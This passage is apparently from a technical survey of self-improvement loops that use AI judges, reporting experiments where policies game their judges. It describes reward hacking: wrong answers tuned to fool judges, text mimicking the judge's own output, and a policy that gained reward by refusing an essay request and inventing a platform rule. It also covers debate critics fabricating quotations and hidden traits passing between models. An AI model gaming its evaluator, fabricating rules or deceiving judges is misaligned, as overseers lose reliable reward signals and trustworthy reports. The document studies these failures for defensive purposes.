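In one of the three runs, the false-positive rate rose from 0.651 to 0.906, while the judge went on rejecting about 3.5% of right answers. With the average accuracies, that gives

- before training: 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.51
- after training: 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 ≈ 0.72.

The final gap averaged 0.735 across all three runs, and about 70% of it existed before training began. The judge was lenient from the start, and training made it nearly useless for filtering answers. Keeping only the answers it passed would have raised accuracy from 21% to 28% at first, but only from 20% to 21% by the end.

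The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, which makes f equal to 1 and m equal to 0. It is then 1 − a, and it can't be larger, because no judge can pass more than 100% of the answers. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but in this form it is simple arithmetic that no experiment could contradict. A version that uses the accuracy before training could fail, because it assumes that accuracy doesn't fall. Experiments can also show how close training gets to the ceiling:

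| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling (1 − accuracy) | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, maths, reasoning off | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 8B, maths, reasoning off | 32.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 4B, maths, reasoning on | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The negative gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, means the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones. A policy that is usually right leaves little room for a large gap, even on hard problems. For example, Qwen3 4B with reasoning on solved 64% of a set of difficult competition problems, and the gap before training was only 0.09.

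The judge's strictness also matters. When Llama 3.1 8B was both policy and judge, it accepted 13% of its own wrong answers before training, compared with 65% for Qwen3 4B, and training inflated its pass rate less. Zhou therefore suggests multiplying the starting false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong as an early warning. For the main experiment, this gives 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51.

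### What caused the rise

When one model is both policy and judge, a rising pass rate could be caused by evaluator drift. Zhou tested this by freezing the original judge and having it grade the new answers. On a sample of 128 questions, the frozen judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Because the judge was frozen, the increase must have come from changes in the answers. The wrong answers it accepted after training were tidy, slightly shorter than before, and contained arithmetic mistakes, so the policy had not simply learned to write longer answers.

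A second control replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key and kept everything else the same. Training on the judge's verdicts had raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. With the answer key, the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflated pass rate. Even with perfect labels, two rounds on a few hundred questions couldn't teach the model much, so the flat accuracy is weaker evidence against the judge than the rising pass rate.

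Zhou then had other models grade the same answers. None of them except Qwen3 4B had taken part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after | Right answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
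| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% | 64% |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, so the policy had found mistakes that the other judges also tended to miss. The largest judge kept the most ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong ones. Training against the Llama judge, which comes from another model family, left a gap of 0.40, compared with about 0.61 for self-judging on the same sample.

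### Judge panels under training

The panel in the last row of the table passes an answer only if all three judges accept it. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers after training (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). It accepted 55%, close to the 57% that its strictest member accepted alone. This is the same loss of effective judges described in the previous section, measured here on answers that training had shaped.

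Zhou attributes this to all three judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, a sufficiently plausible wrong answer will win every vote. Zhou proves that no voting rule can prevent this, as long as an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer. The proof assumes that plausibility is the only thing the judges have in common, and it doesn't cover panels with a member that runs code or looks up the answer.

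In Zhou's runs, a policy trained against the whole panel learned to convince all three judges, although a team might hope that a panel would work better than one judge. The panel accepted 41% of the policy's wrong answers before this training and 73% after it, while accuracy didn't change. Qwen3 14B, which wasn't used in the training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%. A panel's false-positive rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will remain as a reward.

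The same thing can happen without any training. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B, with its reasoning on, write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and had a judge select one to keep. Unit tests that the judge never saw gave the true pass rate. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points higher than the true one. With 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. With Qwen3 8B as the judge, the gap with 16 programs was 38 points. Neither DPO nor suppressed reasoning can explain these results.

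The coding test also shows how much a pass rate can depend on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a strict prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate for the programs it selected was 11 percentage points lower than their pass rate on the tests. With a lenient prompt, it was 72 points higher, although the model was choosing from the same programs.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject an answer when in doubt didn't help much. With that prompt, Qwen3 4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers after training. The judge could see the proposed solution while it worked, and it seems to have followed that solution.

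Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer before comparing, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate dropped to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still in the prompt. Hiding that answer gave the same rate, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. On the average-speed question, it accepts 45 km/h only if it also got 45. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3 4B solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason, so its false-positive rate should be at most about 7%. The real figure was lower because two wrong answers often differ.

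Zhou also trained the policy using this kind of judge, which could not see the policy's answers. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented a false gain, but accuracy again stayed roughly flat.

Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge's independence, but the experiment changed the grading rule as well as the order of the steps. The original judge gave a score, while the new one had to find an exact match. In a later test with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved problems first could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the one that scored answers directly had only 256. Some of the improvement may come from the stricter rule or the longer reasoning.

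#### When the judge can't solve the task

This method has a bigger problem when used for self-improvement. The judge could solve 93% of the problems because Zhou let it reason, while the policy had to answer without reasoning. In an ordinary loop, the team would let the policy reason too. The judge would then have about the same ability as the policy and would often make the same mistakes.

Suppose the model and its judge each answer the average-speed question with 45 on 60% of attempts and with 40, the right answer, on 20%. The judge will then accept 45 on 60% of attempts and 40 on only 20%, so the wrong answer earns three times as much reward on average. Majority voting would also favor the wrong answer.

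The coding test confirms that the benefit of committing first depends on the judge's ability. Committing first cut the final difference for Qwen3 8B from 38 points to 23. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the difference grew from 59 points to 64.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of short Python programs, and the best two in each batch served as examples for the next. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests.

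| Task | Ordinary judge (two runs) | Judge that solves the task first (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the interval task, the programs merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge found the line responsible, described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. On the duration task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed text it should have rejected. In one of the two runs, the final programs passed the same share of hidden checks as the judge's program, 0.667, while the evaluator's score was 0.99.

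A team can test for this problem before training by having the judge solve tasks with known answers. Gozel's test took twelve calls per judge and cost at most about 15 pence. Opus solved the interval task once in three attempts and never solved the duration task. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times, and as an ordinary judge it let through only 4 bad programs out of 96, so a more capable model is not always the better judge of a particular task.

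The perfect result on the interval task may be partly luck. The judge wrote its own solution once per run, and it had solved this task only once in three separate attempts. If it had committed to a faulty program, the search could have reproduced the fault, as it did with the durations. Teams using this method should check the committed answers against an anchor wherever one exists.

Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, also examined the default judge settings in eight widely used software frameworks. None of the 24 relevant settings made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine told the judge to work through the problem while it could see the policy's answer. With that approach, Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

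The other requirement is that answers can be matched exactly. A program can compare two numbers, but two good summaries of a report may share almost no sentences. For tasks like summarization, Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a marking scheme or a set of tests, but has not tried this.

### Repeat runs and an independent replication

Zhou repeated the self-judging loop with Gemma 3 12B and five random seeds. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. Answers in those runs also grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. In the other two runs, the pass rate fell slightly. A team that ran this loop only once would have had a 40% chance of seeing no problem, so one clean run is weak evidence that a loop is safe.

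All of Zhou's policies had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest gaps came from models that weren't allowed to reason. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, let small Qwen2.5 policies reason by writing out full solutions to GSM8K problems. The policies trained with GRPO against frozen judges, which saw no reference answer and replied with a single yes or no. The table shows results on 200 separate problems for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters that started at 33% accuracy.

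| Judge | Answers accepted before training | Answers accepted after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% | 94% | 21% |

Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than four points at any check. Training on the true answers raised the accuracy of the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points but brought no detectable gain for the smaller one, so the smaller policy's failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. However, the smaller policy didn't collapse when trained on the true answers, ending at 32% accuracy, so its collapses in the other runs can be attributed to the judges.

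With the OLMo-2 1B judge, the final gap was 98 points. A ceiling based on the starting accuracy would have been 67 points, so a team should recalculate the ceiling as accuracy changes.

The larger judge from each family was harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families gave very different results. The errors were often simple. One solution added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted it with a score of 0.82.

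Wang also found less transfer between judges than Zhou did. When training produced wrong answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge, those answers fooled a Llama judge hardly more often than ordinary wrong answers did. Those that fooled the larger Qwen judges transferred in part. A second judge from another family may therefore catch more wrong answers than Zhou's results suggest when the training judge is weak.

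#### Two ways to misread an audit

In Wang's runs, accuracy on the training samples often rose without any improvement on the test problems. In two pairings checked after 50 steps, accuracy had risen by 13 and 23 points with random sampling, but had changed by less than half a point and by 3.5 points when the policy always chose its most likely token. The policy had become more consistent at giving answers it already favoured, which is the sharpening described earlier. This also happened when it trained on true answers. An audit should therefore use the same sampling settings before and after training, and ideally test both ways of generating answers.

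The program that reads the answers can also make mistakes. Some policies stopped marking their final answers in the expected format, which can look like a loss of accuracy if nobody checks the program's results. Wang checked 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, and found that the program was mistaken about 5.7% of them. Most of these errors came from one pairing.

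### Open-ended tasks

The evidence is harder to interpret when there is no answer key. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that cheap, imperfect judges often train models well. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, with judges marking each answer against a rubric, and three frontier models scored the results. On hard medical questions, Qwen3 8B scored 0.16 before training and 0.34 after training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge, as high as with any other judge in the comparison. Marking with Gemma cost about 99% less than with the frontier models.

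When Qwen3 8B trained with a copy of itself as the judge, its score fell to 0.08. This judge had matched Gemma 4 26B on a test of marking accuracy, with both scoring 0.76 on F1, a measure of agreement. Self-judging may not be the reason for the fall, because two smaller Qwen3 policies also ended below their starting scores with this judge. Plesner and colleagues could not identify the cause. Still, the result shows that a judge's marking accuracy before training may not predict how it will affect the policy.

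The good results don't necessarily contradict Zhou's. A rubric lists what the judge should look for, which brings in information from outside the loop, whereas Zhou's judge had to decide what was correct on its own. The frontier models also graded against the rubrics, so they couldn't detect a problem that the rubrics left out.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a worse result with general instructions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring and others didn't. Policies trained against the ones that didn't eventually got nearly full marks from them, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and adding a KL penalty or rubrics written by the gold judge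 didn't prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, which would normally count as success. But Liu and colleagues read the answers of one such policy and found that, when asked for an essay on good habits, it produced a refusal, the made-up text of a platform rule banning essays, and praise for the refusal. The same trick appeared throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to target it, without success. The policy also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

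GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so this result doesn't prove that the trick would fool every other judge. The reasoning judges had also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and may have picked up its weak points, which would make the gold judge a poor independent check. Training against judges that hadn't learned from that reasoning led to the usual pattern, in which the gold judge's scores fell. A person who read twenty of the answers would have noticed the problem.

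Policies can learn such tricks even without weight updates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop in which a program repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to raise its pass rate with a judge. The program found that the judge favoured certain keywords and put them in a standard opening for every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the explanations did not improve. Human labels on a small sample gave little protection. The developers had tuned the judge until it agreed with people on 80% of cases in a set of 15 code directories, but it agreed on only 51.9% in the full set of 54 repositories.

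A reference text can partly replace an answer key. *QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, has the judge score a reference report alongside the agent's. Without the reference, about half of the reports got close to full marks, which made them hard to rank. Scoring the two together makes the scores more comparable, but it doesn't show whether the claims are true.

### Debate as a remedy

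In a debate, one model proposes an answer, another argues about it, and a judge decides. A critic rewarded for finding mistakes might point out errors the judge would otherwise miss.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a weaker, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One copy of the policy solved a maths problem and another criticised the solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, for example, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Training in both roles updated the same weights, and the answer key was used only for measurement.

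Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the judge, partly by inserting text made to look like the judge's. Such text appeared in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's rewards rose while accuracy fell. With debate, which adds a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap. The stability matters more than the 2.1-point gain, because a team without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

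Debate gave the policy a second way to fool the judge. In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limiting objections to 150 words fixed this, but left less room to explain subtle errors. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic started to invent quotations and make false accusations. Letting the solver reply made the judge's decisions more reliable again. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues also found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to mislead the judge, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes preventing this as an open challenge.

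The critic also needs to know something that the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on code and logic puzzles, without training any of the models. In three pairings, adding a critic cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that debate may add little when one model plays every role. If the solver, the critic and the judge all wrongly believe that the average speed is 45 km/h, the critic has no correct objection.

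An earlier success with trained debaters relied on this kind of advantage. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used DPO to train a Llama 3 8B model to argue about short stories. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a single model to persuade it brought no such improvement. A debater could win by quoting a decisive passage, whereas the judge in Zhou's loop could already see the whole problem.

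Debate also takes more training than an ordinary judge. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. They tested the method only on maths with checkable answers. It may work less well on essays or advice, where the judge would have more trouble telling a sound objection from a persuasive one.

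## How errors pass from one model generation to the next

If a judge accepts a wrong answer, that answer can affect later models as well as the current one. The team may fine-tune the next model on it or use it as the preferred answer in a preference pair. If the model trained this way becomes the next judge, it may accept the same error in new answers.

### How fast an error can grow

Suppose each round multiplies the odds of an error by a constant k. If the error appears in a share p of the answers now, its share after the next round is

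k × p / (1 + (k − 1) × p).

An error in 1% of answers has odds of 1 to 99. If each round doubles those odds (k = 2), they reach 32 to 99 after five rounds, which puts the error in about 24% of answers. The growth is hard to notice early on, because after two rounds the error is still in fewer than 4% of answers, and someone who read 50 of them would find about two with the error.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derive this kind of growth for a loop that trains only on selected outputs. In each round, the model produces several candidates and a selector picks one with probability proportional to e^reward. With many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^reward and rescales, so a k of 2 corresponds to a reward lead of ln 2, or about 0.69. Fewer candidates weaken the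 effect. By their formula, the same lead multiplies a rare error's frequency by about 1.33 with two candidates and by 1.6 with four. The derivation assumes that training reproduces the selected data exactly.

An error grows if k is above 1, stays the same if k is 1, and fades if k is below 1. In practice k can change, especially if the judge starts to share more of the policy's errors. If k rose from 2 to 4 in steps of 0.5 over the five rounds, the error would reach 68%, compared with 24% if k stayed at 2.

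Outside data slows the growth. If a share s of each round's training data comes from outside and contains the error at a rate q, then

next share = (1 − s) × [k × p / (1 + (k − 1) × p)] + s × q.

The table shows what happens with k at 2.

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected outputs only | 1% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 24% | 100% |
| 20% outside data without the error | 1% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 60% |
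| 50% outside data without the error | 1% | 0.99% | 0.97% | 0.95% | 0% |
| 50% data from the original model | 1% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 7.3% |

To eliminate the error, error-free data must make up at least 1 − 1/k of the total, which is half when k is 2. In the earlier example of a judge that overrated one kind of answer by 0.2 points, k was about 7.4, so the error-free share would have to be 86%. Few teams have that much outside data, and correcting the judge, which lowers k, may be easier.

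Experiments with image models are consistent with this. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding real images moved the outputs back towards the real distribution, but a limited number of them did not undo the effect of malicious selection.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a mostly harmless habit spread through several of the company's models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time, but the words became noticeably more common with GPT-5.4.

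A second investigation found that the goblin mentions were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting whose prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. By those figures, goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with the Nerdy setting as without it. A third of the mentions came from responses without the setting.

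To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI then found that mentions of the words rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

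The habit could also pass to later models through their training data. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the example answers that the model learns to imitate, and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. According to OpenAI, the reward made creature words more common in model outputs, some of those outputs became fine-tuning data, and training on them strengthened the habit.

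OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes OpenAI's stopgap, an instruction in Codex telling the model not to mention them unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Such an instruction can suppress a habit without changing the weights.

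The case is good evidence that a reward intended for one setting can change behaviour in others. The evidence that fine-tuning data carried the habit forward is weaker, because OpenAI reports no comparison between models trained with and without the affected examples. GPT-5.5 may also have trained against the faulty reward itself. OpenAI gives relative increases without a starting rate, so nobody outside the company can estimate k. This was ordinary product development, in which people chose the rewards and the data. A loop with less human involvement might have run longer before anyone noticed.

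Most errors are harder to trace than a distinctive word. No keyword search would find every answer that averages two speeds incorrectly, for example. A team should therefore record which model wrote each training example, in which round, and which guidance model scored it. When the team finds an error, it can remove the affected examples and pairs, along with any judge trained on them, and restart from a model that predates those examples.

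### Model collapse

Repeated training can also make a model forget things. If the sample a model learns from happens to leave out a rare but valid method, the model has no examples of it to pass on.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this process model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and later generations may bear little resemblance to the original data. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly.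 Those models also trained for twice as many passes through the data, so the original articles may not fully explain the smaller decline.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers usually keep old data when they add new data. They trained small models from scratch on children's stories and had each generation produce as many new stories as the original set contained. For a model with 9 million parameters, the loss on held-out stories started at 1.82 (lower is better). By the fourth generation, it had risen to 2.39 when new stories replaced the old ones but fallen to 1.74 when the stories accumulated. Because accumulation also increased the amount of training data, a third version used only new stories but matched the size of the accumulated set. Its loss still rose to 2.18, so keeping the original stories mattered.

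Less varied sampling made replacement much worse. At a lower temperature, which makes a model choose likely words more often, the loss reached 5.82 by the fourth generation under replacement but stayed at 1.75 under accumulation.

In a simplified setting with linear models, they could calculate the error exactly. If the first model's error is 1, then after n generations the error is

- with replacement: n
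- with accumulation: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds 1.65.

At the tenth generation these give 10 and 1.55.

Some of the later dispute comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has collapsed if its error keeps growing without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the model with one trained on the same amount of real data. In the linear example, an error of 1.55 is not collapse by the first definition because the error stays bounded, but it is severe collapse by the second because ten times as much real data would reduce the error to about 0.1.

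*Context Collapse* (2026) cites both a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows and a 2025 paper arguing that many predictions of catastrophe depend on unrealistic training conditions. Pure replacement is less disputed, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that it leads to collapse in a simple statistical model. Accumulation is harder to assess because the amount of generated text may grow faster than the amount of human text. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests this case by adding both kinds of data while the real share shrinks, and counts the generations until performance drops below a set threshold.

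Model collapse is mainly a loss of variety, so the remedy is to keep the original data and add new outside data where possible. Filtering alone can reduce variety further if the filter mostly keeps typical answers. Accumulating every output isn't safe either, since wrong answers that a judge accepted would stay in the dataset. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a more careful way to accumulate data. In each round, a strong labeller writes answers to a selected set of new instructions, and the team adds them to all the earlier verified data and trains the same base model on the whole collection.

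### Repeated self-refinement

The scores a model gives its own work can become inflated even when its weights don't change. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six language models repeatedly criticise and rewrite their own answers, keeping a rewrite only if the model scored it higher. The tasks included translation, maths problems, and writing a text using a given list of concepts.

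A graduate student scored 50 examples of Yoruba-to-English translation from before refinement and after ten steps. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale before refinement and by 14.6 points after it. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The human scores did not measurably improve for either model, although the text became more fluent according to an automatic measure.

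One source sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4's first translation described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human took off 11 points. After two rewrites, the wording had changed slightly but the mistake remained. The human still took off 11 points, but GPT-4 now gave the translation a perfect score.

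The acceptance rule helps explain this, because keeping the highest-scoring rewrites also favours those the model overrated. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when models picked the best of several translations. Llama 2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points on average, and the one it rated best out of 32 by 20.9 points.

The overrating grows here, while the mistranslation persists. A team that filtered such outputs by the model's own scores would add the mistake to its training data with the highest score. Feedback worked much better when it came from a separate model that could see a reference translation. When that model identified the location, type and severity of each error, the translations improved and the overrating fell. It did not supply corrections, so the translating models could fix many mistakes once these were reliably identified. Larger size also helped. Overrating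 levelled off after about five steps for the largest Llama 2 model but kept growing for the two smaller ones.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

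The leakage score compares each judge's win rate for its own student with the average win rate the two judges give that student. The excess is expressed as a percentage of that average. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's excess is 10/50, or 20%. If Gemini favours its own student equally, the score for the pair is 20%.

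The table shows results for this pair of teachers with Mistral 7B as the student.

| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data's author learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row covers two training steps, in which one Mistral model learned from the large model's answers and a fresh Mistral model then learned from the first one's answers. Nearly all the bias survived the extra step, so this evidence points to inheritance rather than amplification. The size of the bias also depended on the models, and the scores for GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3 were close to zero.

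The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the student wrote the answers and the large models only labelled preference pairs for DPO, a setup closer to how a self-improvement loop usually works. Leakage rose with the share of data from the related model, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

The judges were generally no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. Yet a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable features. Rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting roughly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini, but changing only the wording had less effect.

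Filtering out wrong answers does little to reduce this bias, because right answers can carry it too. The safest remedy is to evaluate the policy with a judge unrelated to any model that wrote its training data. If no such judge is available, human labels can help. In a test on human-labelled comparisons, Li and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's judgments using a separate held-out set, which reduced their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. In the same test, neither telling the judge to avoid the bias nor paraphrasing the answers reduced it.

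### Subliminal learning

Some traits can pass between models through data that shows no sign of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues found this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), with full results in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They had a "teacher" model write training data for a "student" that started from the same weights. In one experiment, the teacher was prompted to love owls but wrote only sequences of numbers, and a program removed any output in the wrong format. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on 10,000 of these examples, and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

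A second experiment is closer to a self-improvement loop. The teacher had learned to write insecure code, which also made it give hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues had it solve school maths problems, kept only solutions with the right final answer, removed any that another model flagged as suspicious, and trained a student on the rest. About 8% of the student's answers to neutral questions were harmful, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Some answers recommended murder, though nothing in the training data did. Checking solutions against an answer key therefore doesn't show whether they carry an unwanted trait.

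The effect depended on the two models having the same or closely matched starting weights. Cloud and colleagues analyze a teacher that has taken one small training step away from the weights it shared with the student. They prove that if the student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any data, it can't move in the opposite direction from the teacher and will almost always move at least slightly in the same direction. The proof doesn't show how large the effect will be.

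Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the transfer is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% before training. OpenAI has not published the details of its fine-tuning service, so it is unclear whether the GPT results above depend on LoRA.

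*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to pass a preference for owls down a chain of ten student models. Each student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers generated by the model before it. The first teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The students inherited the preference, but it slowly faded, with the odds of mentioning owls falling by about 16% per generation between the first and tenth students. These figures are averages over three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.

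When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activations still showed the trait on every test prompt. Adding one student's internal change to the original model made it talk about owls, even without the system prompt. A test of behaviour under one prompt can therefore miss a trait that would appear under another.

In the number experiments, models pick up a trait that the training data doesn't openly reward. If a judge also favours the trait, selection could strengthen it more than it fades, and k could rise above 1.

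Useful abilities can also pass from teacher to student this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to general instructions. In the most successful set-up, the student's letter-counting score rose by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student from a different model family did not improve. A reported gain may therefore come from the model that wrote the training data rather than from anything a reader can see in the data.

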